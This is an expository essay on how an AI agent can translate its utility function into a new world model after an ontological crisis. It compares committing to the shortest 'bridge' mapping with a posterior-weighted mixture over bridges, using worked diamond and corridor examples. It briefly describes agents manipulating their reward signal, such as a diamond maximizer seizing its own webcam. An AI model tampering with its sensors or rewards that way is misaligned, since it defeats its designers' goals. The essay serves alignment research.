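# Choosing between world models' translations: a Bayesian mixture over bridges or the single shortest bridge

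## What is a bridge between world models, and when does an agent need one?

An artificial agent that plans ahead needs a model of the world, which it uses to predict what each action will lead to, and a utility function, which gives every state in that model a number for how good it is. Designers write the utility function in terms of a model they understand. If the agent later replaces that model with a better one, the new model has different states, and the old utility function assigns them no numbers. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems of agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the same event as one where the things the agent values turn out to be missing from the better model.

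A bridge is a mapping, possibly a probabilistic one, from states of an agent's new world model to states of its old one. The agent needs it when its utility function is defined on the old model. To evaluate a new state, the agent maps it to the old model and applies the utility function to the result. Usually more than one bridge fits the evidence, and two that fit equally well can give the same state different values. The agent could act on the single best bridge, roughly the simplest one that fits, or average over all the candidates, with more weight on the simpler ones.

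### Diamonds, before and after nuclear physics

The best-known example comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains AI alignment. It describes an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define as a count of the carbon atoms that have covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. In the example, the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. The agent's model represents each atom as a token with a number for its type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens.

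Then the agent learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and no type-6 tokens anywhere. A human chemist in this position would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, and carry on. Arbital calls that step utility rebinding, and adds that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. (This seems a little harsh on de Blanc, who at least has one for small models.)

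The agent could also rebind its goal to something other than "six protons." A carbon-14 nucleus has six protons and eight neutrons, while the common kind of carbon has six of each. It forms the same bonds but weighs more. The old model had no neutrons, so the old goal doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. One bridge turns every six-proton nucleus into a type-6 token. Another does so only for nuclei with six protons *and* six neutrons, and turns carbon-14 into a token of some other type. The two bridges agree almost completely on ordinary diamonds, but choosing between them can decide a question of value, even when it looks like a technical detail. Arbital compares the choice to the question of how much chimpanzees matter, which becomes sharper once people think of a person as an assembly of cognitive parts, some of which chimpanzees have.

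An agent doesn't need a bridge if its goal refers only to its sensory inputs, because the possible streams of input stay the same whatever model it adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that maximizes the numbers arriving on a reward channel, works this way. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them that the agent may learn to manipulate. For example, a diamond maximizer that wanted *pictures* of diamonds would do best to seize its own webcam. Another objection, to the set-up itself, is that an agent whose prior and utility function share one fixed ontology never faces a choice of bridge. It will explain quantum experiments by, say, a giant computer built of classical atoms that simulates quantum physics, and go on valuing the atoms.

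An agent that does change models may have no usable bridge between them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) considers designers who describe the valued objects in advance and leave the agent to find matching structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching its environment for something that does. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which translation between two models' internal variables is guaranteed to be possible. Identical predictions alone don't guarantee this, because two models can agree about everything observable and still have quite different parts inside.

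### Sending the old goal through a map

De Blanc works with small models that have a finite number of hidden states. Each time the agent acts, the model moves to its next state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and that next state produces an observation. The old utility function U takes a state of the old model and returns a number. A bridge b takes a state of the new model and returns a state of the old one. Applying b and then U gives the agent the function it was missing, from states of the new model to numbers.

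His bridges are probabilistic. For each new state s, the bridge gives a probability b(t | s) to every old state t, and the translated utility of s is the average

V(s, b) = Σ b(t | s) · U(t),

where the sum runs over the old states. If a bridge sends some new state with probability one half to an old state containing ten diamond-bound atoms, and otherwise to one containing none, the translated utility is 5.

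De Blanc sets three requirements for choosing a map between the two models. The map should depend on the models' structure, not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that their states pair off one to one with all the probabilities preserved, the map should be such a pairing. If they are nearly isomorphic, the map should nearly be an isomorphism. He defends the last requirement by arguing that both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

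That defence is reasonable for small revisions, but it helps less with the cases that make the problem interesting. In his own opening example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature and then switches from classical atoms to quantum mechanics. The requirements also don't always narrow the choice to one map. Two old states can behave identically but differ in utility, and then an isomorphism can swap them.

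De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. To test a pair, he translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there, translates that result back, and compares it with the first model's own prediction. He measures the mismatches with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the pair with the lowest total. In a toy example where a corridor turns out to have five cells instead of four, the search stopped at several different maps, and he kept the best. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, one reader called the search for specific algorithms "doomed or at least highly premature", and another asked why he had chosen that divergence, which is not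 symmetric. De Blanc himself describes the method as ad hoc. For our purposes, it lacks a way to measure how much more credible the best map is than the runner-up.

### Measuring a bridge in bits

One such number is the description length of a bridge, K(b), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes b given both world models as input. The bridge "six protons make a carbon token" needs a short program, and adding a condition on neutrons makes the program somewhat longer. A bridge that arbitrarily assigns each of a thousand new states to one of four old ones needs about 2,000 bits just to write out the table, two for each state.

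This is the conditional complexity that Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, defines for objects in general. He requires the programs to be self-delimiting, which means that no program that produces an output can be the beginning of a longer one that also does. Codes with this property are called prefix codes. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives an example in which the letters a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. A reader can split 01011 into a, b, c without any separators. If the codeword for c were 01 instead, 010 could stand for either "ab" or "ca".

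A prefix code lets us turn codeword lengths into weights that behave like probabilities. If you toss a fair coin forever and write down the results as 0s and 1s, the sequence has a 1/2 chance of starting with 0, a 1/4 chance of starting with 10, and a 1/4 chance of starting with 11. Since no codeword is the beginning of another, a sequence can start with at most one of them, so the chances cannot add up to more than 1. The same argument works for any prefix code, where a codeword of L bits has a chance of 2^−L. This is Kraft's inequality, and *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) proves it in essentially this way. The shortest programs for different bridges also form a prefix code. So if each bridge gets the weight 2^−K(b), the weights sum to at most 1, and the agent can use them as prior probabilities, meaning its degrees of belief before it looks at the evidence.

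No program can compute K in general. If one could, a programmer could use it inside another program that goes through all strings of bits in order and prints the first one whose K is above a million. That program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program of under a million bits can print. An agent can still approach K from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer and recording the shortest one so far that yields the bridge. The estimate never rises, and it converges to K, but as Gács points out, one never knows how far to go for a given accuracy. In practice, people who use description lengths choose a more limited language in which they can find the shortest description. Grünwald does this throughout, and accepts that some regularities will go unnoticed.

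So far the evidence has played no part. A two-part code brings it in. To send someone a body of data D, first describe a hypothesis, then describe the data with that hypothesis's help. For a bridge the total is

K(b) + L(D | b), with L(D | b) = −log₂ P(D | b),

so that data to which the bridge gives a high probability cost few bits. Grünwald's example is a table of heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Anyone who states the law of falling bodies first has only the heights and the small timing errors left to write down.

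For the diamond maximizer, D could be a log of samples that the agent labelled while it still used its atomic model. Suppose the proton-only bridge takes 10 bits and the proton-and-neutron bridge takes 12 (the numbers are invented). The prior alone then favors the proton-only bridge by 4 to 1. But suppose also that the old instruments sorted samples partly by weight, and some heavy carbon appears in the log under another name. The proton-only bridge gives the log a probability of 1/16, which adds 4 bits, and the other gives it 1/2, which adds 1 bit. The totals are 14 and 13, so the proton-and-neutron bridge is now the shortest in the sense of having the smallest total, even though its own program is longer.

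Bayes's rule gives the same ranking. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gives the data, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The results are the posterior probabilities, the agent's degrees of belief after seeing the evidence. Vitányi and Li's *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* takes logarithms of the rule to show that the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability has the smallest sum of the two terms. The sums for the two carbon bridges differ by 1 bit, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1. If they are the only candidates, their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

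### Two policies

The last concept needed is expected utility, which *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains as the average utility an agent would get if it could run the same gamble many times. For example, a 90 percent chance of ten diamonds and a 10 percent chance of none is worth nine. P(s | a) denotes the probability, in the new model, that action a leads to state s.

Under the **committing policy**, the agent finds the shortest bridge, b₀, and ignores the rest. It picks the action that maximizes

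Σ P(s | a) · V(s, b₀),

summed over new states.

Under the **mixture policy**, the agent keeps every candidate bridge and weights each by its posterior probability. It picks the action that maximizes

Σ P(b | D) · [ Σ P(s | a) · V(s, b) ],

where the outer sum runs over bridges and the inner one over new states. With the numbers above, a carbon-14 atom in a diamond is worth 0 to the committing agent and 1/3 to the mixture agent. An ordinary carbon atom in a diamond is worth 1 to both.

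Neither name is standard, but both policies have relatives in the literature. De Blanc commits to one map, though he chooses it by fit and not by length. The mixture descends from work on agents that are unsure of their own goals. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, in a passage that LessWrong's *value learning* quotes, to give an agent a pool of possible utility functions with a probability for each. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) keeps such beliefs in a separate distribution from beliefs about what actions lead to, just as P(b | D) and P(s | a) are separate here. And *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) notes that averaging over reward functions comes to the same thing as having one averaged reward function. None of these works is about bridges, but the algebra carries over: the mixture agent, too, ends up maximizing a single utility function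 on the new states, just not one that any single bridge would give it. (Arbital would rather have the agent ask its programmers than do this.)

The same choice arises in prediction. Vitányi and Li imagine a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and an observer who gives these two hypotheses probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Under the more probable hypothesis, the chance of heads on the next toss is 1/3. The weighted average over both is 4/9, which is the better prediction given what the observer believes. But the coin has a definite bias, which further tosses will reveal. It is much less clear that there is a similar fact about whether carbon-14 was part of the old goal. If an agent is unsure what its goal means in the new model, should it weight every candidate meaning by its probability, as with the coin, or choose one meaning before planning?

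## How does the length of a bridge become a probability?

Both policies start from the posterior probability of every candidate bridge. Bayes's rule combines the prior weights 2^−K(b) with the likelihoods, which are the probabilities that the bridges assign to the evidence. The likelihoods are awkward because a bridge is a translation manual, which doesn't predict anything.

A bridge gives the evidence a probability once the agent combines it with the old model. The agent uses the bridge to translate its current state, uses the old model to predict where an action will lead, and compares that prediction with the translation of the state the action actually led to. The better the two agree, the more probable the evidence is under that bridge.

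### A corridor that turns out to be longer

The map search in de Blanc's paper is the nearest thing in the literature to such a score. Write b for the bridge and r for the return map, from old states to new ones. For each action x, the matrix T₁ˣ holds the new model's transition probabilities, with one column per starting state, and T₀ˣ holds the old model's. A₁ and A₀ hold what the agent's sensors show in each state. De Blanc wants four approximations to be as close as possible:

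- r T₀ˣ b ≈ T₁ˣ, for every action x
- b T₁ˣ r ≈ T₀ˣ, for every action x
- A₀ b ≈ A₁
- A₁ r ≈ A₀

The products run from right to left, so the first line stands for the detour through the old model and back. (De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra map in the two sensor terms, and the matrices then don't fit together. His prose has the version above.) He scores each column by its Kullback-Leibler divergence,

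D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log₂ [P(i) / Q(i)],

where P is the model's own prediction and Q the roundabout one. This is the average number of extra bits per outcome that a code built for Q spends when the outcomes really follow P.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it pushes against an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

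The best of ten hill-climbing runs produced a map that sends the new end cells to the old end cells, new cell 2 to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. The new middle cell has no natural counterpart, and the map sends it to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496. With this map, only the right-hand cell has utility 1, which agrees with de Blanc's intuition.

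The column for a step left from the middle cell shows where the misfit comes from. The step leads to new cell 2 with certainty. On the roundabout route, the middle cell becomes old cell 2 or old cell 3, and the step left then leads to old cell 1 or, with probability 0.496, to old cell 2. The return map sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715 and never sends old cell 1 there. The route therefore gives new cell 2 a probability of 0.496 × 0.715, or about 0.35, so this column adds 1.5 bits.

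After a round trip through both maps, the middle cell comes back as itself with probability 0.276, and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbors. De Blanc's remark that the round trip nearly recovers the starting information is therefore too strong for this cell.

### Why evidence needs a count

A divergence is a rate, measured in extra bits *per observation*, whereas K(b) is a number of bits counted once. De Blanc's total therefore can't be meaningfully added to a program length.

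Grünwald illustrates the difference with two people who compress the same data, each with a code built for the wrong distribution. If one code is worse on average, even by a fraction of a bit per outcome, then its total falls behind by an amount that grows in proportion to the sample. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, write out the resulting trade-off for a source that draws each symbol independently. After t symbols with observed frequencies α, the hypothesis θ with the highest posterior probability is the one that minimizes

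K(θ) + t · D(α ‖ θ),

with K(θ) for the length of the hypothesis's own description. Suppose that one hypothesis is 10 bits shorter than its rival but fits worse by 0.1 bits per observation. It leads for the first hundred observations and trails ever after.

De Blanc's sum doesn't depend on t, and it counts every combination of cell and action once, whether the agent has tried it a thousand times or never. To use the sum as evidence, the agent has to multiply each column by the number of times it took that action from that cell.

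Zero probabilities are also a problem. A deterministic bridge makes its predictions in this corridor with certainty, and an outcome with probability zero takes infinitely many bits to encode, so one wrong prediction would rule the bridge out for good. That would eliminate every sensible candidate here. Crossing the corridor takes four steps in the new model and three in the old one, so any deterministic bridge that respects the sensors must make a wrong prediction somewhere. The usual remedy is to allow for error, as Grünwald does when he adds a noise term to turn a polynomial into a probability distribution.

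### Three bridges and their posterior

Take three deterministic bridges, each written as the old cells that it assigns to new cells 1 to 5:

- A = 1, 2, 2, 3, 4
- B = 1, 2, 3, 3, 4
- C = 1, 2, 2, 2, 4

A and B differ only in where they put the middle cell. C sends all three inner cells to old cell 2 and never uses old cell 3. De Blanc's own criterion would rule out C, since the return trip could never reach a state that the old model predicts. Suppose the shortest programs for A, B and C take 12, 14 and 8 bits. These lengths are invented, but it makes sense for C to have the shortest program, because "ends to ends, everything else to cell 2" is a short rule.

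The evidence comes from eight moves. The agent starts at the left end, pushes against the wall twice, walks four steps to the right end, and pushes against that wall twice. Before each move, it translates the cell it is in, and the old model predicts the next old cell. Suppose the old model gives the predicted cell probability 32/35 and each of the other three 1/35. Encoding the next old cell then takes 0.13 bits if the prediction is correct and 5.13 bits if it is wrong.

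All three bridges fit the old model at the walls. On the walk, A goes wrong once, at the step from new cell 2 to new cell 3. It translates both as old cell 2, but the old model predicts a move to old cell 3. B also goes wrong once, one step later, and C goes wrong on three of the four steps. To the nearest bit, the misfits are 6 bits for A, 6 for B and 16 for C. The sensors add nothing to these totals because all three bridges get them right.

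| Bridge | Program | Misfit | Total | Relative weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 bits | 6 bits | 18 bits | 64 | 0.79 |
| B | 14 bits | 6 bits | 20 bits | 16 | 0.20 |
| C | 8 bits | 16 bits | 24 bits | 1 | 0.01 |

The weights are 2^−18, 2^−20 and 2^−24, multiplied here by 2^24 to make them whole numbers. They sum to 81, and dividing by 81 gives the last column. On the prior alone, C would have had 93 percent. Eight moves were enough to bring it down to about 1 percent. (The example is even a little kind to C. A complete code for the log would also have to say which new cell lies behind each old one, which would take 2 more bits for A and B and nearly 5 for C.)

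In general, the posterior probability of a bridge is

P(b | D) = 2^−[K(b) + L(D | b)] / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all candidates. Z is the same for every bridge, so the bridge with the smallest total in the exponent has the highest posterior probability. The committing policy acts on that bridge, which in the table is A. C has a shorter program, but "shortest bridge" refers to the total, misfit included. Neither policy needs Z to choose an action, since dividing all expected utilities by the same number doesn't change their order.

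Poland and Hutter show that there is a best candidate even among infinitely many. The weights sum to at most 1, so only finitely many can exceed any given size. For example, at most 2^18 bridges can weigh as much as A does. If two candidates tie for the largest weight, Poland and Hutter suggest taking the one with the larger prior weight.

For this to work, the second term, L(D | b), has to be −log₂ P(D | b). Vitányi and Li also study an "ideal" version that replaces it with the length of the shortest program for the data, given the hypothesis, and this version can disagree with Bayes. In their example, a process produces n zeros in a row. The two hypotheses, each with prior probability 1/2, are that zeros and ones are equally likely and that they aren't. Bayes's rule favors the second by about n bits. The ideal version favors neither, because "n zeros" is a short description under either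 hypothesis. The same would happen with bridges. C's errors are perfectly regular, so a short program could list them all, and the penalty would almost stop growing however long the agent walked.

### What is the evidence evidence of?

Except for rounding, De Blanc's map is an even blend of bridges A and B. Translated utility is an average over old states, so an agent that commits to this single probabilistic bridge gives every cell the same utility as an agent that mixes A and B equally. Whether an agent counts as committing or mixing therefore depends partly on which bridges are on its list.

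The likelihood can favor either bridge depending on where the agent walks, even though walking teaches the agent nothing about the corridor. The agent already knows that there are five cells and what each action does. Suppose it paces back and forth between new cells 2 and 3. Bridge A translates both as old cell 2, so it is wrong at every step, while B is always right. The first such step lowers A's log-likelihood by 5 bits more than B's, which turns odds of 4 to 1 for A into 8 to 1 for B. If the agent paces between new cells 3 and 4 instead, A is always right and B is always wrong.

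Unlike a run of coin tosses, this "evidence" depends on where the agent chooses to walk. De Blanc's flat count, one for every cell and action, can't be steered in this way, but it has no sample size and can't be weighed against program length. An agent could avoid the problem by fixing D in advance, for example as the log it kept before it changed models. However D is chosen, anything arbitrary in that choice carries over to the posterior.

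### Many programs, one map

So far, K(b) has been the length of one program, but every map has endlessly many. Bridge A can come from a table with five entries, from a rule such as "subtract one after cell 2", or from either of these with some useless instructions added. If the prior really is the chance of producing a bridge by tossing a coin for each bit of a program, then the proper weight of A is the chance of hitting *any* program that computes it:

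Q(b) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where the sum runs over all programs p for b, and |p| is a program's length. The forum post *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* presses this point. Having many codes, it argues, is another way for a function to be simple, and the shortest code alone misses it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* accordingly takes the sum as its prior from the start. (Solomonoff induction is prediction with all computable hypotheses at once, the simpler ones weighted more heavily.)

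Levin's coding theorem shows that −log₂ Q(b) and K(b) differ by at most a constant that is the same for every b. One half of the proof is immediate. The shortest program for b contributes 2^−K(b) to the sum that defines Q(b), so Q(b) is at least 2^−K(b).

The other half is that an object with a lot of total weight must have a short program, even if that weight is spread over many long ones. *The Coding Theorem*, an explainer on LessWrong, proves this with a construction that runs all programs in parallel, one step of each in turn, and keeps a running total of the weight behind each output. Whenever an output's total first passes one of the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the construction gives that output a new codeword of roughly matching length. The thresholds halve each time, so the codewords for one output use up only about twice its total weight, and an extra bit on each is enough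 to fit them all into a prefix code. A decoder reruns the procedure until it assigns the given codeword to an output. A heavy output therefore has a short program, made of its codeword and the decoder, and the decoder's length is the constant.

A bridge's K takes both world models as given, so the agent needs a conditional form of the theorem. Vitányi (2012) proves one in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, after noting that the literature relied on it without a complete written proof. The theorem is false if conditional probability is defined in the usual way, as the probability of the pair divided by the probability of the condition. Instead, the machine has to receive the world models as a separate input, and the coin tosses supply only the program.

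So the shortest program can replace the sum, up to a constant. That constant hardly matters when comparing C with A over a long log, but it could matter a great deal when comparing A with B. Suppose A has one program of 12 bits and B has eight programs of 14 bits, and ignore all longer ones. Then B's total weight is 2^−11, twice A's, although A's program is shorter than any of B's. The theorem allows this because it gives no numerical bound on the constant.

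The choice of programming language has the same effect. The length of a description can differ by up to a constant between two general-purpose languages, and Grünwald warns that with small samples the chosen hypothesis may therefore depend on arbitrary details of syntax. A and B are mirror images, so if one language makes A shorter by 2 bits, a language that counts cells from the right could just as easily make B shorter. The posteriors of 0.79 and 0.20 are calculated correctly, but I wouldn't treat the 4 to 1 ratio as a finding about corridors.

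(The theorem also concerns finite strings. A bridge between two finite models is a finite table, provided that its probabilities are fractions, so it qualifies. For probability distributions over endless sequences, the gap between the two measures can keep growing.)

### Counting the world model too

While the new model is fixed, its own length doesn't matter. It would add the same number of bits to every total and cancel in the rescaling. But an agent that has just given up one model may well have several candidates for the next. De Blanc expects a practical agent to spread its probability over many models, with the utility function translated into each of them before anyone switches the agent on. Such an agent has to compare pairs, each made of a world model M and a bridge, and the length it needs is

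K(M) + K(b | M) + L(D | M, b),

where the old model is taken as given throughout.

The agent has to count the length of the world model too, because part of a bridge can be moved into it. Suppose that the plain five-cell model takes 40 bits. A second model describes the same corridor but also labels the cells 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, and it takes 48 bits. Its bridge only has to read the label, which takes 2 bits. This gives the same translation as C, with the same misfit of 16 bits. If the agent counts only bridge and misfit, the total is 18 bits, the same as A's. That count misses the 8 bits of C's table, which are now in the world model. With the world model included, A's total is 58 bits and the relabeled version of C's is 66, so the odds are 256 to 1 for A.

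The reverse trick works on an agent that counts only the length of the world model. A program that runs all possible programs is short, and its output contains every computable world. The bridge would then hold all the real content, because it has to pick out the right part of that output. Counting both lengths prevents both tricks, because moving a table between the world model and the bridge barely changes the total.

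Bill Hibbard's agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* penalizes the length of the world model but not the length of the bridge. Hibbard wanted to stop agents from tampering with their own sensors to make things look good, so he defined utility on the agent's model of the environment instead of its observations. The agent gives each candidate environment program q the prior weight 2^−|q|, multiplies this by the probability that q assigns to the agent's history of actions and observations, and keeps only the program with the highest product. Utility is then a function of that program's internal states. If the agent is unsure which states the program has passed through, it averages over them.

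In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three yes-or-no variables, and the agent's sensors show two of them. The agent scores a point whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed", but it isn't told what that variable is. The two visible variables run through a cycle of seven steps. Since they have only four combinations, the cycle must also depend on something hidden. Hibbard checked 1,458 candidate rule sets by computer, and only the true one reproduced the cycle (in two versions that differ in the order of two inputs). Once the agent has learned this model, the phrase in its goal can refer to the model's hidden variable.

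Program length also affects the choice of numerical parameters. One of the variables follows its rule 99 percent of the time. Even if a nearby fraction fits a long log slightly better, the agent will still tend to settle on 99/100 because it is shorter to write. Similarly, a two-part code would round de Blanc's 0.503 to one half until there was enough data for the extra digits to save more bits than they added.

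A bridge would connect the phrase to the variable, but Hibbard leaves that step to a matching algorithm. If the phrase matches several things in the learned model, his scheme has no way to rank the matches, whereas a length for each bridge would at least give an order. He keeps a single model mostly for practical reasons. One program with some randomness can describe a noisy world that would otherwise take a distribution of deterministic programs, and he wants a utility function that a real machine can compute. The agent also uses the winning program to make its predictions, so a program that is one bit behind has no influence on what the agent believes or wants. If new evidence puts that program ahead, the agent switches to it for both at once.

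## When do the mixture and the shortest bridge recommend different actions?

De Blanc's corridor agent wants to stand at the right end. Bridges A, B and C all send new cell 5 to old cell 4, so the best plan under each of them is to walk to new cell 5, and it makes no difference whether the agent commits to one bridge or averages over all three. The two policies can part ways only when some other bridge ranks the available actions differently from the shortest one. Even then they may agree, because the other bridge has less weight. How much has to be at stake before it changes the decision depends on the bit gap. (No source seems to have made this comparison for bridges, so the derivations in this section are our own, except where the text names a source. They need only standard decision theory.)

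### Stakes against bits

Take the shortest bridge b₀, a second bridge b₁ whose total code length is d bits greater, and two actions x and y. Write E(x, b) for the expected utility of x as translated by b. Suppose that x is better under b₀, by

g₀ = E(x, b₀) − E(y, b₀),

and that y is better under b₁, by

g₁ = E(y, b₁) − E(x, b₁).

The committing agent does x. The mixture agent multiplies each gain by the posterior probability of its bridge, and does y if P(b₁ | D) · g₁ exceeds P(b₀ | D) · g₀. A gap of d bits means odds of 2^d to 1, so the condition for switching is

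g₁ / g₀ > 2^d.

With a gap of 1 bit, y has to gain more than twice as much under the longer bridge as it loses under the shorter one. The factor is 8 with a gap of 3 bits and 1,024 with a gap of 10 bits.

In the diamond example, the bridge that excludes carbon-14 was 1 bit ahead of the one that counts it. Suppose the agent can make either an ordinary diamond of 10 atoms or a carbon-14 diamond of N atoms. The ordinary diamond is worth 10 under both bridges. The carbon-14 diamond is worth 0 under the shortest bridge and N under the other, so g₀ is 10 and g₁ is N − 10. The mixture agent switches to carbon-14 once N exceeds 30, while the committing agent makes the ordinary diamond however large N is.

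If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, then g₁ can't exceed 1. A bridge that trails by 10 bits can then change the decision only if the two actions differ by less than 1/1,024 under the shortest bridge, which makes it little more than a tie-breaker. (Without a ceiling on utility, no gap is large enough to rule out a switch.)

When there are more than two actions, the mixture agent may choose one that isn't the best under any bridge. Suppose the agent can make 12 atoms of ordinary diamond, 33 atoms of carbon-14 diamond, or both a 10-atom ordinary diamond and a 12-atom carbon-14 diamond. Under the shortest bridge, these options are worth 12, 0 and 10, and under its rival they are worth 12, 33 and 22. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the weighted averages are 12, 11 and 14, so the mixture agent makes one diamond of each kind.

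### The corridor with a different goal

Suppose the corridor agent's goal is to stand in *old cell 2*, which is worth 1. All three bridges map new cell 2 to old cell 2. A and C also map new cell 3, the middle cell, to old cell 2, but B maps it to old cell 3. Suppose also that reaching new cell 2 carries a penalty 0.1 larger than reaching new cell 3, perhaps because the floor is rough there. The two destinations compare as follows under the posterior probabilities from the eight-move log.

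| Destination | Under A (0.79) | Under B (0.20) | Under C (0.01) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| New cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |

The committing agent acts on A and goes to cell 3. The mixture agent goes to cell 2, giving up 0.1 to be in a cell that counts under every bridge. It makes this choice by comparing averages, with no added aversion to risk.

If we ignore C, whose weight is tiny, the switching rule gives the point at which this choice flips. Going to cell 2 instead of cell 3 loses 0.1 under A and gains 0.9 under B, a ratio of 9. B is 2 bits longer than A, so A has only 2² = 4 times B's weight, and the mixture agent switches to cell 2. It would go to cell 3 if B were more than log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits longer than A.

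The two policies therefore disagree whenever B is longer than A by up to 3.2 bits. That range is fairly narrow, since changing the programming language can easily shift the gap by a bit or two. Both agents would go to cell 3 if a new language needed 2 more bits for B, and to cell 2 if it needed 3 fewer.

### How much can committing cost?

Suppose that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and write W(a) for the mixture's expected utility of an action a, that is, the average of E(a, b) over all bridges, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Let x be the committing agent's choice and y the mixture agent's. By the mixture's standard, committing loses

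W(y) − W(x) = P(b₀ | D) · [E(y, b₀) − E(x, b₀)] + Σ P(b | D) · [E(y, b) − E(x, b)],

where the sum runs over all bridges other than b₀. The first bracket can't be positive, because x is the best action under b₀. Each bracket in the sum is at most 1. So the loss is at most 1 − P(b₀ | D), the posterior probability of everything other than the shortest bridge. In the corridor, this limit is 17/81, or 0.21, and the actual loss is 0.10.

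This measure of the loss assumes that averaging is the right standard. Under bridge A, the mixture agent is the one that loses, by giving up the 0.1 for the rough floor. The same argument in reverse shows that this loss can't exceed the posterior odds against the shortest bridge, which are 17 to 64 here, or 0.27.

The committing agent also overestimates how well it will do, at least by the mixture's standard. It expects 1 from cell 3, where the average over bridges is 0.80. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) calls this general effect "out-of-sample disappointment", a risk for any agent that replaces its posterior distribution with a single best estimate. The average is a more reliable forecast, though according to the notes this depends on whether the assumed models and the prior are valid. For bridges, it is also unclear what event would disappoint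 the agent, since it will not learn from anything that happens in the corridor that the middle cell was never old cell 2.

The bound is small only if the shortest bridge has most of the posterior probability, which it may not have even when it is the most probable bridge. Suppose there are 1,024 other bridges, each 8 bits longer than the shortest. Each has 1/256 of the shortest bridge's weight, so together they have four times its weight. The shortest bridge then has probability 1/5, and the committing agent can lose up to 0.8. If an action is better under all 1,024 bridges but worse under the shortest, the mixture agent takes it whenever the gain under each of them is more than a quarter of the loss under the shortest.

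It is easy to see how such a crowd could arise. Say the shortest bridge has a total of 20 bits. A rival rule for translating states has a total of 18 bits but leaves ten yes-or-no details open, such as how to classify ten rare isotopes, and each detail takes 1 bit to settle. Filling them in every possible way gives 1,024 complete bridges of 28 bits. None of them comes near the shortest bridge, even though the rule they share is 2 bits shorter than it. The committing agent misses this because it compares only complete bridges, and so its choice depends on how finely its list divides them. (Moral theories raise a similar difficulty, since one can also count them more or less finely.)

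### Sudden reversals

If A and B are the only bridges, the committing agent's loss is greatest when they are almost tied. When A is barely ahead, the mixture values cell 3 at about 0.5 and cell 2 at 0.9, so the committing agent loses about 0.4 by going to cell 3. Evidence worth a small fraction of a bit can then put B ahead. The committing agent turns around and goes to cell 2, because its valuation of cell 3 has dropped from 1 to 0.

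The same evidence hardly changes the mixture agent's valuations. It can also reverse that agent's decision, but at a gap of 3.2 bits, where the agent values the two cells equally and loses nothing by choosing either. The committing agent reverses at a gap of zero, regardless of the stakes.

The reversals may never stop. Poland and Hutter construct an example with two hypotheses about a sequence of bits generated by a fair coin. The ratio between the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the data approaches 3/4 but keeps crossing it. With prior weights of 3/7 and 4/7, the hypotheses tie at that ratio, so the lead keeps changing forever with probability at least 3/4. They also show that the lead settles if every hypothesis treats the symbols as independent and gives each symbol either probability zero or at least some fixed minimum.

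Endless changes of this kind do little harm to a forecaster, because the two hypotheses' predictions become nearly identical. But bridges that give nearly identical predictions can still assign very different values to the same state. A diamond maximizer that commits to whichever bridge is currently shortest could therefore spend its time converting its stock from one isotope to another and back.

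### Acting on one averaged bridge

De Blanc's map acts like an equal mix of A and B, and any other mixture can be rewritten as a single bridge too. For each new state s and old state t, average the probabilities that the candidate bridges give:

b̄(t | s) = Σ P(b | D) · b(t | s).

In the corridor, this bridge sends the middle cell to old cell 2 with probability 65/81 and to old cell 3 with probability 16/81. The translated utilities average in the same way:

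V(s, b̄) = Σ P(b | D) · V(s, b).

If no further evidence about the bridges will come in, an agent that acts on b̄ alone does exactly what the mixture agent does.

The same holds for plans with many steps. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that collects a reward in each state it visits but is unsure which reward function is right. They prove that the best policy for the average reward function is also the best policy under this uncertainty, provided that total rewards are bounded. Their proof extends an older result for small environments, mainly by showing that the averages can be taken in either order.

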